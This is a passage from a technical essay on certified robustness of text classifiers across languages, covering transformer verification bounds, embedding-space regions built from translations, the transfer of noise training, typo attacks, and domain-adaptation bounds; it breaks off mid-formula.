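which is never below 0.5 in the box. This proves that A wins, where interval bounds gave −1. The products in attention get similar treatment. If $x$ is at least $l_x$ and $y$ is at least $l_y$, then $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ can't be negative, which rearranges to the linear bound $xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$.

A zonotope, a shape made of a centre plus adjustable steps in fixed directions, is another way to keep track of shared causes. Write the inputs as $x_1 = 2 + \lambda_1$ and $x_2 = 1 + \lambda_2$, with each λ between −1 and 1. The sum is $3 + \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ and the difference is $1 + \lambda_1 - \lambda_2$, so $\lambda_1$ cancels when the second layer subtracts one from the other. DeepT, a verifier for transformers that Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, uses zonotopes. Casadio and colleagues say it handles much larger networks than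 the verifier of Shi and colleagues, although their own table lists networks of around a million parameters for both.

The encoders used for cross-lingual transfer are much larger. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, a 2022 paper on word substitutions, found that interval bounds gave no usable certificate for BERT because they grew exponentially with depth. Casadio and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the best performer in a 2024 verification competition, can handle tens of millions of parameters, while BERT has about 110 million. The twelve layers of the smaller XLM-R contain roughly 85 million weights, excluding the vocabulary table. That is close to α,β-CROWN's limit, but the limit comes from convolutional networks, which have no attention layers.

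Researchers are still improving the bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest ε within which an encoder's prediction is provably stable. But as of October 2026, no deterministic proof appears to cover a whole encoder of XLM-R's size.

### The embedding gap

A practical way around the size limit is to leave the encoder unverified and verify only the small classifier that takes its output. The encoder turns each sentence into one vector, so unequal lengths are no longer a problem. But the region now lies in the encoder's output space, and it is hard to know which sentences the encoder maps into it.

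Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. At worst, a proof about infinitely many points applies only to the sentence at the center of the region, or guarantees the wrong label for a sentence that the encoder has misplaced. They argue that no encoder can fully avoid this, because no program can compute similarity of meaning in general.

They propose reporting three figures together:

- Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier proves a single label.
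- Generalisability is the share of new sentences with the intended meaning that fall inside the regions.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from another class.

They measured these on two English tasks, recognising questions about whether the speaker is a robot and recognising medical queries. Each sentence became a vector of 30 numbers, and the classifier had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons.

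Some regions were cubes of a fixed size around each sentence's embedding. Others were the smallest boxes containing the embeddings of all the versions of an altered sentence, after the axes were rotated to fit the data more closely. The alterations included typing errors, deleted or reordered words, changes of tense, and paraphrases from a language model. The smallest convex shape around the points, their convex hull, would be tighter than a box, but computing it in 30 dimensions takes too long.

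These are the results in per cent for a classifier with ordinary training, using a verifier called ERAN. The boxes come from word changes for the robot task and from paraphrases for the medical one:

| Region | Robot: proved | Robot: new sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 each way | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cube, 0.05 each way | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
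| Box around altered versions | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |
| One box for the whole class | 0.00 | 50.91 | 0.00 | 37.13 |

The small cubes are easy to prove but contain almost no new sentences, just 10 of 11,209 on the medical task. On that task, the boxes yield ten times as many proofs as the larger cubes and contain about the same share of new sentences. On the robot task, almost nothing could be proved until the classifier was trained against the worst points in each box and checked with Marabou, a complete verifier. With these changes, the share of proved boxes rose to 45% on the robot task and 82% on the medical task. α,β-CROWN proved 88% of the same medical boxes.

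In a later experiment they combined the typing errors and word changes with paraphrases from the model Vicuna. The verifier proved 73.5% of the medical regions for their best classifier, and the proved regions contained 70.6% of the test sentences. The test sentences seem to be the same ones used to draw the boxes, since their number matches the number generated for that purpose. If they are, that may explain why the two figures are so close, and 70.6% overstates how well the regions capture new wording.

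Embedding errors were rare, occurring in no more than 3 of 3,400 robot regions and none of the 989 medical ones. But most of the sentences used to test for them were on unrelated topics, and an encoder that separates medical questions from small talk may still place a sentence very close to its negation. In the robot task, adding "not" to "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" leaves the label unchanged, but in natural language inference it could turn an entailment into a contradiction.

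The alterations were less reliable. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's paraphrases for the robot task. One judged that 78% had kept their label and the other 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones. Every paraphrase that changes the label stretches a box towards sentences that don't belong in it.

### A box around translations

Casadio and colleagues list 17 verification methods for text, including their own, and none builds its regions from translations, though a study outside their list may have done so. Their method could easily be adapted by replacing the altered sentences with translations and using a multilingual encoder. The calculations below apply their method to this case and are not published results.

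A box has a clear advantage over a ball because it stretches only towards the translations. In the encoder E5's space, balls around two typical English product listings would overlap before they reached the Spanish translations, but boxes drawn from each listing to its own translation need not overlap. In 30 dimensions, a cube centred on the English vector and reaching equally far in every direction would have about a billion ($2^{30}$) times the volume of a box with the English and Spanish vectors at opposite corners.

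Such a thin box is unlikely to contain the next translation. Suppose we have $n$ versions of a sentence and a new one that comes from the same process. In any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$, so it falls outside the range of the others with probability $2/(n+1)$. With $m$ coordinates along axes fixed in advance,

$$P(\text{new translation outside the box}) \le \frac{2m}{n+1}.$$

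To keep this below 10%, we would need about 600 translations of the same sentence with 30 dimensions, and more than 15,000 with the 768 dimensions of the smaller XLM-R. A translation system could produce that many, but the result would apply only to that system's further output.

Covering a new language is harder. XNLI has each sentence in 15 languages. If the languages were interchangeable and the 30 coordinates independent, a box around 14 versions of a sentence would contain the fifteenth 1.4% of the time. If instead the same two versions were at the extremes of every coordinate, the figure would be 87%. The actual rate is probably between the two, and lower for a language like Swahili that is far from most of the others.

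Widening the box would capture more translations but make the proof harder. In E5's space, translation into Spanish moves a listing about 2.7 times as far as a light rewording. Stretching every side by that factor would multiply the volume by more than $10^{12}$ in 30 dimensions. When Casadio and colleagues drew larger boxes around clusters of related sentences, ERAN proved at most 6% of the boxes, even after robust training. If much of the movement is an offset that all sentences share, rotating one axis to match it would let the box grow in that direction alone. A zonotope could do the same with one long step along the offset. On the medical task, a verifier that supports both shapes proved 56% of regions with zonotopes and 29% with rotated boxes.

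No verifier can prove a box that contains two translations the model labels differently. The larger XLM-R changes its prediction between English and Swahili on at least 15.2% of XNLI items, so a verifier could prove at most 84.8% of the boxes that contain both versions of an item.

XNLI would also make a good test of embedding error, since each premise has three hypotheses with different labels. A researcher could draw a box around the versions of one hypothesis and check whether any of the 30 versions of the other two fall inside. This would be a much harder test than using sentences about other subjects, because the three hypotheses often share a topic and many words.

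Even a box that passed this test might not need a verifier. To use the guarantee, the system must check that a new sentence's vector lies inside the box, which takes one comparison per limit. It could then return the box's label without running the classifier. That answer would be as stable as a verified one, and its correctness would depend in the same way on which sentences the encoder puts in the box. As with smoothing, testing ordinary translations directly also gives stronger evidence. The same label on all 600 would give 95% confidence in at least 99.5% agreement on similar translations, whereas the box is only expected to contain about 90% of them.

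Casadio and colleagues propose a more realistic use, which is to put a small verified filter in front of a large language model. The filter would send medical questions, for example, to a system with fixed, carefully checked answers. Someone who deliberately rephrased a question in Swahili could not get past the filter with any wording that falls in a verified region. Whether the filter caught other wordings would depend on its ordinary accuracy in Swahili.

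## Does robustness trained in one language hold in another?

A certificate computed for a Swahili input is valid even if the classifier learned its task only in English, but it may cover much smaller changes than a typical English certificate. The relevant changes are those within the target language, such as typing errors, synonyms and different names. Training on noisy text in one language makes the classifier somewhat more robust in other languages, though much less than in the language of the noisy text.

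### The strength of a certificate in Swahili

The smoothing theorem depends only on the classifier's votes around one input, not on how the classifier was trained, so a radius computed around a Swahili sentence is as trustworthy as one around an English sentence.

What can change is the vote. A classifier that is less sure of itself in Swahili will probably give less unanimous votes, and the certificate shrinks quickly as the majority falls. The table uses the Gaussian radius and the deletion certificate of Huang, Marchant and colleagues, and gives all the remaining votes to the runner-up:

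| Top label's share of the vote (lower bound) | Radius with σ = 0.5 | Word edits covered, deleting 90% of words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.50 or less | none | none |

If the share is 0.99 in English and 0.80 in Swahili, the Swahili radius is about a third as long as the English one. The same radius could also cover fewer real changes in Swahili, because a typing error may move a Swahili sentence further in the embedding space than an English one. A typo often breaks a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. When Tang and colleagues put typos in 40% of the words of English test sentences, BERT's inputs became about 30% longer, but they didn't run this test in other languages.

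Nobody seems to know how much certified robustness is lost in practice. A literature search found no certified accuracy for text in any language other than English. Measuring the loss wouldn't be expensive. Developers could smooth an English-trained classifier, run it on unlabelled Swahili text and compare the radii with those for English. They would need labels only to check how many of the certified predictions are correct.

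### Synonym lists outside English

Certificates against synonym replacement depend more directly on the language because they require a list of synonyms, and an English list contains no replacements for Swahili words.

An incomplete synonym list can make a classifier look more robust than it is. The certificate covers only the replacements on the list, so a shorter list makes certification easier. With an empty list, no word can be replaced, so every prediction is certified and certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. A higher certified accuracy in Swahili than in English could therefore just mean that the Swahili list is missing more synonyms.

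Long lists of replacement words are hard to build automatically. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024) needed replacements in many languages. Some of these languages, such as Aragonese, have no suitable database of word meanings, so the replacements were the words with the most similar vectors in mBERT or XLM-R. A Persian speaker who checked the results found that many of the pairs only rhymed or shared parts of their spelling. One pair matched "story" with "headache". A certificate built on such a list would guarantee that the label stays the same even when a replacement changes the meaning of the text.

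Lists of likely typing errors don't transfer well between languages either. In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) found that the types of noise vary greatly between languages. They built noisy test sets for five languages and four tasks. In zero-shot transfer, multilingual models did clearly worse on these sets than on clean text.

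### Separating accuracy from fragility

Certified accuracy can be lower in Swahili for two reasons: the classifier gets fewer sentences right, or its right answers are less stable. If $A$ is the smoothed classifier's accuracy and $s(r)$ is the share of its correct predictions with a certified radius of at least $r$, then

$$\text{certified accuracy at } r = A \times s(r).$$

Suppose that a classifier is right on 85% of English inputs and certifies 70% of those answers, for a certified accuracy of 59.5%. In Swahili it is right on 65% and certifies half of them, for 32.5%. With the English value of $s$, the Swahili figure would have been 45.5%. So of the 27-point gap between the languages, 14 points come from lower accuracy and 13 from greater fragility. (All these percentages are invented.)

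Tests without certificates also need to separate changes in the noisy score from changes in the clean score. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, trained the language model BLOOM on noisy text to recognise names. In English, the gap between its clean and noisy scores fell from 6.1 points to 3.4, but the noisy score rose by only 0.5 points. The rest of the reduction came from a lower clean score. In Spanish, the noisy score rose by 2.7 points, so more of the reduction came from better performance on noisy text.

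A bias towards one label can also distort comparisons between languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tests models on claims with intact and corrupted evidence. With intact evidence, Llama 3.1 8B got 80.0% right in English and 17.9% in Romanian, and the gap between high- and low-resource languages widened as the corruption became more severe. However, the correct label was overwhelmingly "Refuted", so a model's accuracy depends largely on how readily it gives that answer. The widening gap may not mean that the model reasons less robustly in Romanian.

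### Noise training across languages

*Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* tests most directly whether trained robustness transfers. The researchers trained models to translate several languages into English, adding letter errors to about 10% of the words in the French training sentences and leaving the other languages clean. They then tested all the languages with the same kind of noise.

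These are the results in BLEU, a score for similarity to a reference translation. The last column, calculated here, is the share of the loss that noise training recovered. Arabic, Japanese and Chinese come from a second model, which also had noise only in French:

| Source language | Clean text | Noisy text, ordinary training | Noisy text, French noise in training | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
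| French | 41.9 | 24.2 | 37.9 | 77% |
| German | 36.5 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 19% |
| Spanish | 42.2 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 24% |
| Italian | 39.2 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 25% |
| Arabic | 31.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 27% |
| Japanese | 16.8 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 40% |
| Chinese | 21.1 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 88% |

Training with French noise recovered about three quarters of the loss in French, but only about a quarter in most of the other languages. The high percentages for Japanese and Chinese mean little because letter errors caused almost no loss in those languages. In a separate experiment, training on noisy English sentences paired with French translations recovered about half of the loss when the model translated noisy English into German, Arabic or Japanese. The protection therefore carries over better to a new output language than to a new input language.

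The researchers conclude that robustness to letter errors transfers more easily between related languages, while robustness to word errors transfers more easily between distant ones. The conclusion about word errors depends mainly on Japanese and Chinese, where word errors did far more damage than letter errors and so left more to recover. In Arabic, where each kind of error lowered scores by about nine points, training recovered 27% of the loss from letter errors and 34% of the loss from word errors, a much smaller difference than in Japanese and Chinese.

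The transfer seems to depend on a shared encoder. When each source language had its own encoder, French still improved greatly, but German, Spanish and Italian changed by no more than 0.3 points. This is encouraging for models built on XLM-R or mBERT, which use one encoder for every language. However, the translation models had seen clean training examples in all the test languages, so the transfer was not zero-shot. The gains that Tan and Joty found in Indonesian and Filipino are closer to zero-shot transfer.

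A model can also resist typos yet transfer poorly to other languages. Tang and colleagues tested PIXEL, an English model that reads text as images rather than tokens. With typos in 40% of the words, PIXEL lost 7.2% of its clean accuracy on English natural language inference, while BERT lost 23.7%. But after English fine-tuning, PIXEL averaged only 43.5% on XNLI in five other languages, far below mBERT's average.

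### Fragility in different languages

Real spelling mistakes often hurt performance most in English. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues collected them from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages and inserted them into XNLI. They had fine-tuned their models on all six languages together, so the experiment doesn't test zero-shot transfer. The smaller XLM-R lost 9.6 points in English, 5.4 in Turkish and 3.5 in Hindi.

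Part of the difference comes from the test. Mistakes affected 14% of the English words but 9% of the Hindi ones, and English had nearly twice as many altered verbs as German, French or Spanish. But Turkish lost much less than English even though mistakes affected 15% of its words. Higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the English losses either. As a share of its accuracy above the 33% expected from guessing, XLM-R lost 19% in English, 12% in Turkish and 9% in Hindi. The difference between English and Hindi nearly disappeared in the largest model, mT5 with 13 billion parameters, which lost 5.3 points in English and 5.1 in Hindi.

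Mathematics problems show a different pattern. Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, rewrote 248 school-level problems in nine languages, changing the names or the numbers and adding an irrelevant sentence. They tried five versions of each problem. The table averages their results for ten language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, in per cent:

| Language | Original problems | New names, extra sentence | New numbers, extra sentence | Correct answers lost with new numbers |
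|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.4 | 93.5 | 86.9 | 10% |
| Chinese | 91.0 | 90.3 | 84.8 | 7% |
| Swahili | 89.8 | 87.3 | 80.9 | 10% |
| Igbo | 71.7 | 67.1 | 57.1 | 20% |
| Twi | 43.9 | 37.9 | 31.8 | 28% |

Changing the names in a problem is closer to certification than changing the numbers, because the right answer stays the same. With new numbers, a model that kept its original answer would be wrong, so this version tests whether the model can apply the same method again. Some models may also have seen the original problems during training, which would make the drop in performance larger.

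By either measure, the models are much more fragile in Twi than in English, even after allowing for their lower starting accuracy. But they are about as robust in Swahili as in English, so having less training text in a language doesn't necessarily make models more fragile in it. Comprehension may matter more. In the problems with new numbers, an AI judge found that DeepSeek V3 misunderstood the language in 1.2% of the English problems, 7.2% of the Swahili ones and 62% of the Twi ones. Its arithmetic error rate stayed between 2.4% and 6.0% in every language. If poor comprehension causes both the lower accuracy and the greater fragility, developers may not be able to fix one without the other, even though the two can be measured separately.

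Manafi and Krishnaswamy compared models trained in the target language with models transferred from a related or neighbouring one, over 13 language pairs such as Spanish and Catalan. In the main task, named-entity recognition, they changed both the names and the surrounding words and measured F1, a score that penalises missed names and false alarms. For mBERT, these changes lowered the average F1 of models trained in the target language from 92.5 to 75.8, but that of transferred models only from 74.7 to 70.3.

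This doesn't show that transfer makes a model more robust, because the test replaced only words that also occurred in the model's training data, and a transferred model has usually seen fewer of the target language's words. The clearest case is Arabic and Hindi, which use different scripts. The Arabic-trained model scored 67.2 on Hindi both before and after the changes, almost certainly because there was hardly anything to replace, while the Hindi-trained model fell from 86.7 to 66.7. When the researchers replaced people's given names whether or not they appeared in the training data, both kinds of mBERT model lost about one point. On a second task, choosing the right title for a section of a Wikipedia article, transferred mBERT models lost 5.5 points and those trained in the target language lost 5.4. Transferred XLM-R models lost 9.5 points, compared with 7.6 for those trained in the target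 language.

### Single typos and confident decisions

Unlike these tests, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) searched for the most damaging typing error. It tested Laya, a model that chooses among options described in text. Laya's multilingual version is built on mmBERT. The task was to identify what a user wants, such as a weather report, from a short request. The search added one typo at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the probability of the model's original decision.

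On 200 Portuguese requests, these shares of decisions changed:

| Version of Laya | One typo | Two typos | Three typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Fine-tuned | 27.5% | 59% | 77.5% |

The fine-tuned version was trained on labelled Portuguese requests, so transfer from English can't explain its fragility. Results in English were similar. For example, changing "open temperature" to "open temprature" changed the predicted intent from a weather request to a request to play music.

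Among the decisions that changed, the median probability of the original decision was 0.9999, so high confidence did not indicate that a decision would hold. This figure is the model's probability for a single clean input and does not measure how the model treats neighbouring inputs. It therefore cannot replace the vote share in a smoothing certificate, and putting it into the radius formula with σ = 0.5 would give a meaningless radius of 1.86.

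As with the code-mixing attack, these results set an upper limit on what anyone could certify for this model. No method could certify more than 72.5% of its decisions on these requests against a single typo, or more than 22.5% against three.

Random typos did far less damage. With typos in 10% of the words, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 97.3% in both languages to 94.4% in Portuguese and 94.9% in English. Without typos, the released version was less accurate in Portuguese than in English, at 73.2% against 81.6%, but with typos it lost a slightly smaller share of its accuracy in Portuguese, 6% against 8%.

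But even a small drop can break a guarantee. Many systems use a confidence gate, which accepts an answer only if the model's probability for it passes a threshold. Brom repeatedly chose thresholds on clean text so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be right. In 11 of the 12 tests with typos or mixed noise, the fine-tuned model missed this target in at least 95% of the repetitions.

Adding noise to half of the training examples raised accuracy on Portuguese requests with mixed noise from 93.0% to 94.6%, about halfway back to the clean score, without reducing accuracy on clean text. Brom doesn't report whether the noise-trained model also resists the typo search, and Tan and Joty's results against new attacks suggest it might not.

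## Can accuracy in an unlabelled language be bounded?

Bounding a model's accuracy in a language without labelled data requires an assumption about the labels in that language. The best-known bounds depend on assumptions that are hard to check, and most of these bounds are too loose to use across languages. The most practical assumption is that a correct label stays correct after translation. Under this assumption, developers can bound accuracy on translated text by counting how often translation changes the model's prediction.

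All of these are distributional bounds, so they guarantee nothing about any particular input.

### The domain-adaptation bound

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) bounds the error of a classifier trained on one kind of data and used on another. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on one user's email and used on another's, but the theorem applies equally to a classifier trained on English and used on Swahili.

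Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all linear classifiers on an encoder's sentence vector. Write $S$ for the source language and $T$ for the target language. Apart from an allowance for sampling, every classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\text{error}_T(h) \;\le\; \text{error}_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The middle term compares the languages without using labels. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree at some rate on English sentences and at some rate on Swahili ones. Half the divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers in $H$.

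The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of English and Swahili error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves, and $h^*$ is the classifier that achieves it. If λ is large, no classifier in $H$ works well in both languages, so training on English alone can't be expected to find one.

A numerical example illustrates the proof. Suppose $h$ is wrong on 11% of English inputs, and $h^*$ is wrong on 5% in English and 8% in Swahili. Whenever the two disagree in English, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 16% of English inputs. If half the divergence is 0.06, they disagree on at most 22% of Swahili inputs. When $h$ is wrong in Swahili, it either disagrees with $h^*$ or shares its error, so $h$ is wrong on at most 30% of Swahili inputs. This bound is the sum of the English error of $h$ (11%), half the divergence (6%) and λ (5% + 8% = 13%). The theorem is for two labels, but the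 same argument works for the three labels of natural language inference.

### When a classifier can identify the language

The bound is useless if some classifier in $H$ can separate English from Swahili. That classifier and one that labels every sentence "English" agree on every English sentence and disagree on every Swahili one, so the middle term is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%.

This is normal for multilingual encoders. A linear classifier identifies the language of E5's vectors with 99.9% accuracy. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time in each language, the middle term is at least 0.998.

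The divergence can also be large for classifiers trained on the actual task. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of English inputs, but one is wrong on 25% of Swahili inputs and the other on 60%. They disagree on at most 20% of English inputs and at least 35% of Swahili ones, so the middle term is at least 0.15. These figures are invented, but researchers have found models with similar error rates in English and very different error rates in the target language.

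A smaller $H$ gives a smaller divergence. For instance, the developers could subtract each language's average vector, or allow only classifiers that ignore the directions that identify the language. But λ can rise, because the best joint classifier must come from the smaller set.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term. With $m$ unlabelled sentences in each language, the theorem holds with probability $1-\alpha$ if we add

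$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\alpha)}{m}}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 768 numbers, $d$ is 769. With a million sentences in each language and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 0.60. (The steps of the proof support half of that, 0.30, which is still large.) With 100 million sentences it falls to 0.07. Developers who fine-tune the whole encoder choose from a far richer set of classifiers, for which no realistic amount of text would make the term small.

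λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled text. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists some two dozen groups of bounds and marks about two thirds of them as containing a term that cannot be estimated. Labelled data in both languages does give an upper limit on λ, since any classifier's combined error is at least λ. For the larger XLM-R on XNLI, the combined error is 10.9% in English plus 26.1% in Swahili, or 37%. Even with zero divergence, using this limit in the bound would allow a Swahili error of up to 47.9%, while the labels needed to calculate it already give the actual error, 26.1%.

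### Phonemic spelling

A shared writing system might make languages harder to tell apart. *Mitigating the Linguistic Gap with Phonemic Representations for Robust Cross-lingual Transfer* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2024) converts text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which spells words as they sound. A person's name looks different in English and Korean script but often sounds similar, so its phonetic spellings are often similar too.

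They compared XPhoneBERT, an encoder for phonetic text, with mBERT and with CANINE, an encoder that reads ordinary text one character at a time. These are the accuracies on XNLI in per cent, worked out from the gaps they report:

| Encoder | English | Swahili | Urdu | Gap, English to Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 80.8 | 62.9 | 61.6 | 17.9 |
| CANINE | 75.0 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 15.3 |
| XPhoneBERT | 71.9 | 60.9 | 56.1 | 11.0 |

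XPhoneBERT has the smallest gap, mainly because it scores lowest of the three in English. In Swahili it scores about one point above CANINE and two below mBERT, and in Urdu it scores lowest. The researchers appear to have fine-tuned the models separately in each language, so the gaps don't measure zero-shot transfer.

Jung and colleagues support their approach with a version of the domain-adaptation bound that has no λ. It bounds the difference between a model's errors in two languages by half the divergence plus a sampling term. But their proof covers only the case where one classifier in $H$ labels both languages perfectly. That assumption makes λ, the hardest term to check, equal to zero.

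They don't measure the divergence either. One measure they use instead is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the same set of sentences is arranged in two languages. Phonetic text raised average CKA from 0.46 to 0.72 in the models for named-entity recognition. But CKA subtracts each language's average vector before comparing the languages. If every Swahili vector equalled the English one plus a constant offset, CKA would be 1. A linear classifier could still separate the languages, and the middle term of the bound could be 1.

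Across repeated training runs, higher CKA was associated with a smaller gap in accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The calculation seems to pool 15 runs for Swahili with 15 for Urdu, so a consistent difference between the two languages could account for much of the correlation.

### Wasserstein certificates

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use the Wasserstein distance, which stays informative even when two sets of data have nothing in common. It is the smallest average distance that the examples in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. English and Swahili can therefore be close even though they share no sentences, provided that each English example has a Swahili one nearby.

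Their guarantee needs a form of randomized smoothing. The system adds noise to each input and classifies the noisy copy. If $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

$$\big|\text{accuracy}_P - \text{accuracy}_Q\big| \;\le\; \psi(W), \qquad \psi(W) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point.

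The proof pairs each input from $P$ with one from $Q$. If two paired inputs are a distance $t$ apart, their noise distributions overlap except for a share $\psi(t)$, so the chance of a correct answer can differ between them by at most $\psi(t)$. Because $\psi$ rises more and more slowly as $t$ grows, the average of $\psi(t)$ over all pairs can't exceed $\psi$ of the average distance.

A single noisy copy per input is enough, because the guarantee concerns average accuracy rather than any one prediction. On small photographs, computing a certificate for the whole distribution from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. The distance between a sentence and its translation can also vary, because the guarantee depends on the average distance. A few unusually distant translations raise that average, whereas a pointwise certificate would fail for those sentences.

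Kumar and colleagues certified a classifier against changes of colour, hue, brightness and saturation. For hue, they rotated the colours of each photograph by a random angle from the full circle. A photograph and its hue-shifted version then produce the same set of randomly rotated copies, so the certified accuracy doesn't fall, however large the shift. For colour shifts, a method that keeps one randomly chosen colour channel had a constant certified accuracy of 87.1%. As with identical dictionary sets, the guarantee holds because the system removes the difference before classifying, and it is useful because colour matters little for recognising the objects.

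These image changes have numerical settings that can be combined. Doubling the red in a photograph twice is the same as quadrupling it once. Translation has no such setting. A translation from English to Swahili can't be applied at half strength, and translating the result again doesn't double the change.

One could instead add the noise to sentence vectors, since shifts of a vector do add up. The following calculation applies the theorem in this way and is not a published result. In E5's space, Spanish translations are typically 0.40 from the English product listings, and two random listings are 0.70 apart. Suppose that a task has two equally common labels, and that listings with different labels are on average 0.70 apart. The noise then limits how accurate any classifier can be, because it blurs the two classes together:

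| Noise, σ | Highest possible accuracy in English | Largest possible loss in Spanish | Best guarantee in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.0% | 68.3 points | 27.7% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 31.1 points | 44.7% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 15.9 points | 47.8% |
| 2 | 57.0% | 8.0 points | 49.0% |

No amount of noise gives a guarantee above 50%, the accuracy of a coin flip. This holds whenever the distance to the translations is more than half the distance between the classes. Pointwise certificates fail at the same threshold. In LaBSE's space, where translations are closer together relative to other listings, the best guarantee for Spanish is about 51%. Subtracting a shared offset between the languages would shorten the distances and could improve these figures considerably.

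The theorem also requires labels to stay the same under the shift. Kumar and colleagues define the distance between two examples with different labels as infinite, so if even a small share of labels must change, the Wasserstein distance is infinite. Estimating the distance from unlabelled text doesn't solve this, because the pairing with the smallest average distance might match English entailments with Swahili contradictions. The estimate would then be too small and the guarantee false.

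### Different labels for the same text

Unlabelled data in the target language places almost no constraint on the labels. Suppose the developers have a set of labelled English inference pairs and a huge supply of unlabelled Swahili ones. This data is consistent with at least three labellings of the Swahili pairs. In the first, the labels are what we would expect. In the second, each label is replaced by the next in a cycle: entailment becomes neutral, neutral becomes contradiction, and contradiction becomes entailment. In the third, each label moves two steps along the cycle instead of one.

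The training algorithm receives the same data in all three worlds, so it can't adapt to the one it is in. Each of its Swahili predictions is right in exactly one world. Its accuracies in the three worlds therefore add up to 100%, and at least one is no higher than one third. Everyone assumes that Swahili speakers don't use "contradiction" to mean entailment, but the data doesn't prove it.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions are enough for an algorithm to succeed without labelled target data. They considered a small divergence between the unlabelled source and target distributions, a classifier with low error on both, and covariate shift, where any given input has the same label in both. If either of the first two is missing, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other two assumptions hold.

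The covariate shift assumption is especially weak across languages. English and Swahili share almost no sentences, so hardly any sentence could violate it by having one label in English and another in Swahili. The assumption is true in all three imagined worlds and doesn't help distinguish them. It becomes meaningful only when applied to encoder vectors, where it requires an English sentence and a Swahili sentence that have the same vector to have the same label.

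Even under stronger assumptions, the amount of data needed may be too large. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012) that the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even when a simple classifier labels the target data perfectly. The set of possible sentences is practically infinite. But the paper also describes settings where most of the sample can be unlabelled target text, and the number of labelled source examples needed returns to its usual level. For Swahili, unlabelled text is much cheaper than labels.

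### Hiding the language

The divergence would be zero if the encoder's vectors contained no information about the language. Some training methods pursue this directly by training a second network to identify which language each vector came from, while training the encoder to make that identification fail. These methods usually also keep the source error low, so the first two terms of the domain-adaptation bound both become small.

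Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that this can still fail completely. In their example, each input is one number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for those above −½ and 0 for the rest. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for those below 1½ and 0 for the rest. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, labels every input from both correctly.

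Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input gives both sets the same distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, so no classifier can separate them. But the correct label is now 1 for source inputs above ½ and, in the target, for inputs below ½. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right for one set and wrong for the other, so a classifier's two error rates add up to 100%. A classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on the whole target. The divergence has fallen to zero, but λ has risen from 0 to 1.

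Subtracting an average offset between two languages is the same kind of operation. It can make the two clouds of vectors coincide without placing each sentence near its translation. We can check whether sentences are near their translations with a sample of translated pairs, but not with averages of unrelated English and Swahili text.

### Translation through a shared space

Representations that hide the language can also force errors when the content differs between languages. *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* (Zhao, Hu and Risteski, 2020) proves this for systems that encode every source language into a shared space and then decode from it.

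Suppose a system learns to translate French and Swahili into English. The French training texts cover many subjects, while the Swahili ones are all sports news. If the encoder makes the two languages indistinguishable, the decoder receives the same mixture of vectors from both and must produce the same mixture of English sentences. But the correct translations are mostly about sport for Swahili and mostly about other subjects for French, so many outputs must be wrong.

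Let ε be the largest total variation distance that remains between the encoded languages, and let $D_{\text{out}}$ be the total variation distance between the correct outputs for the two languages. Then

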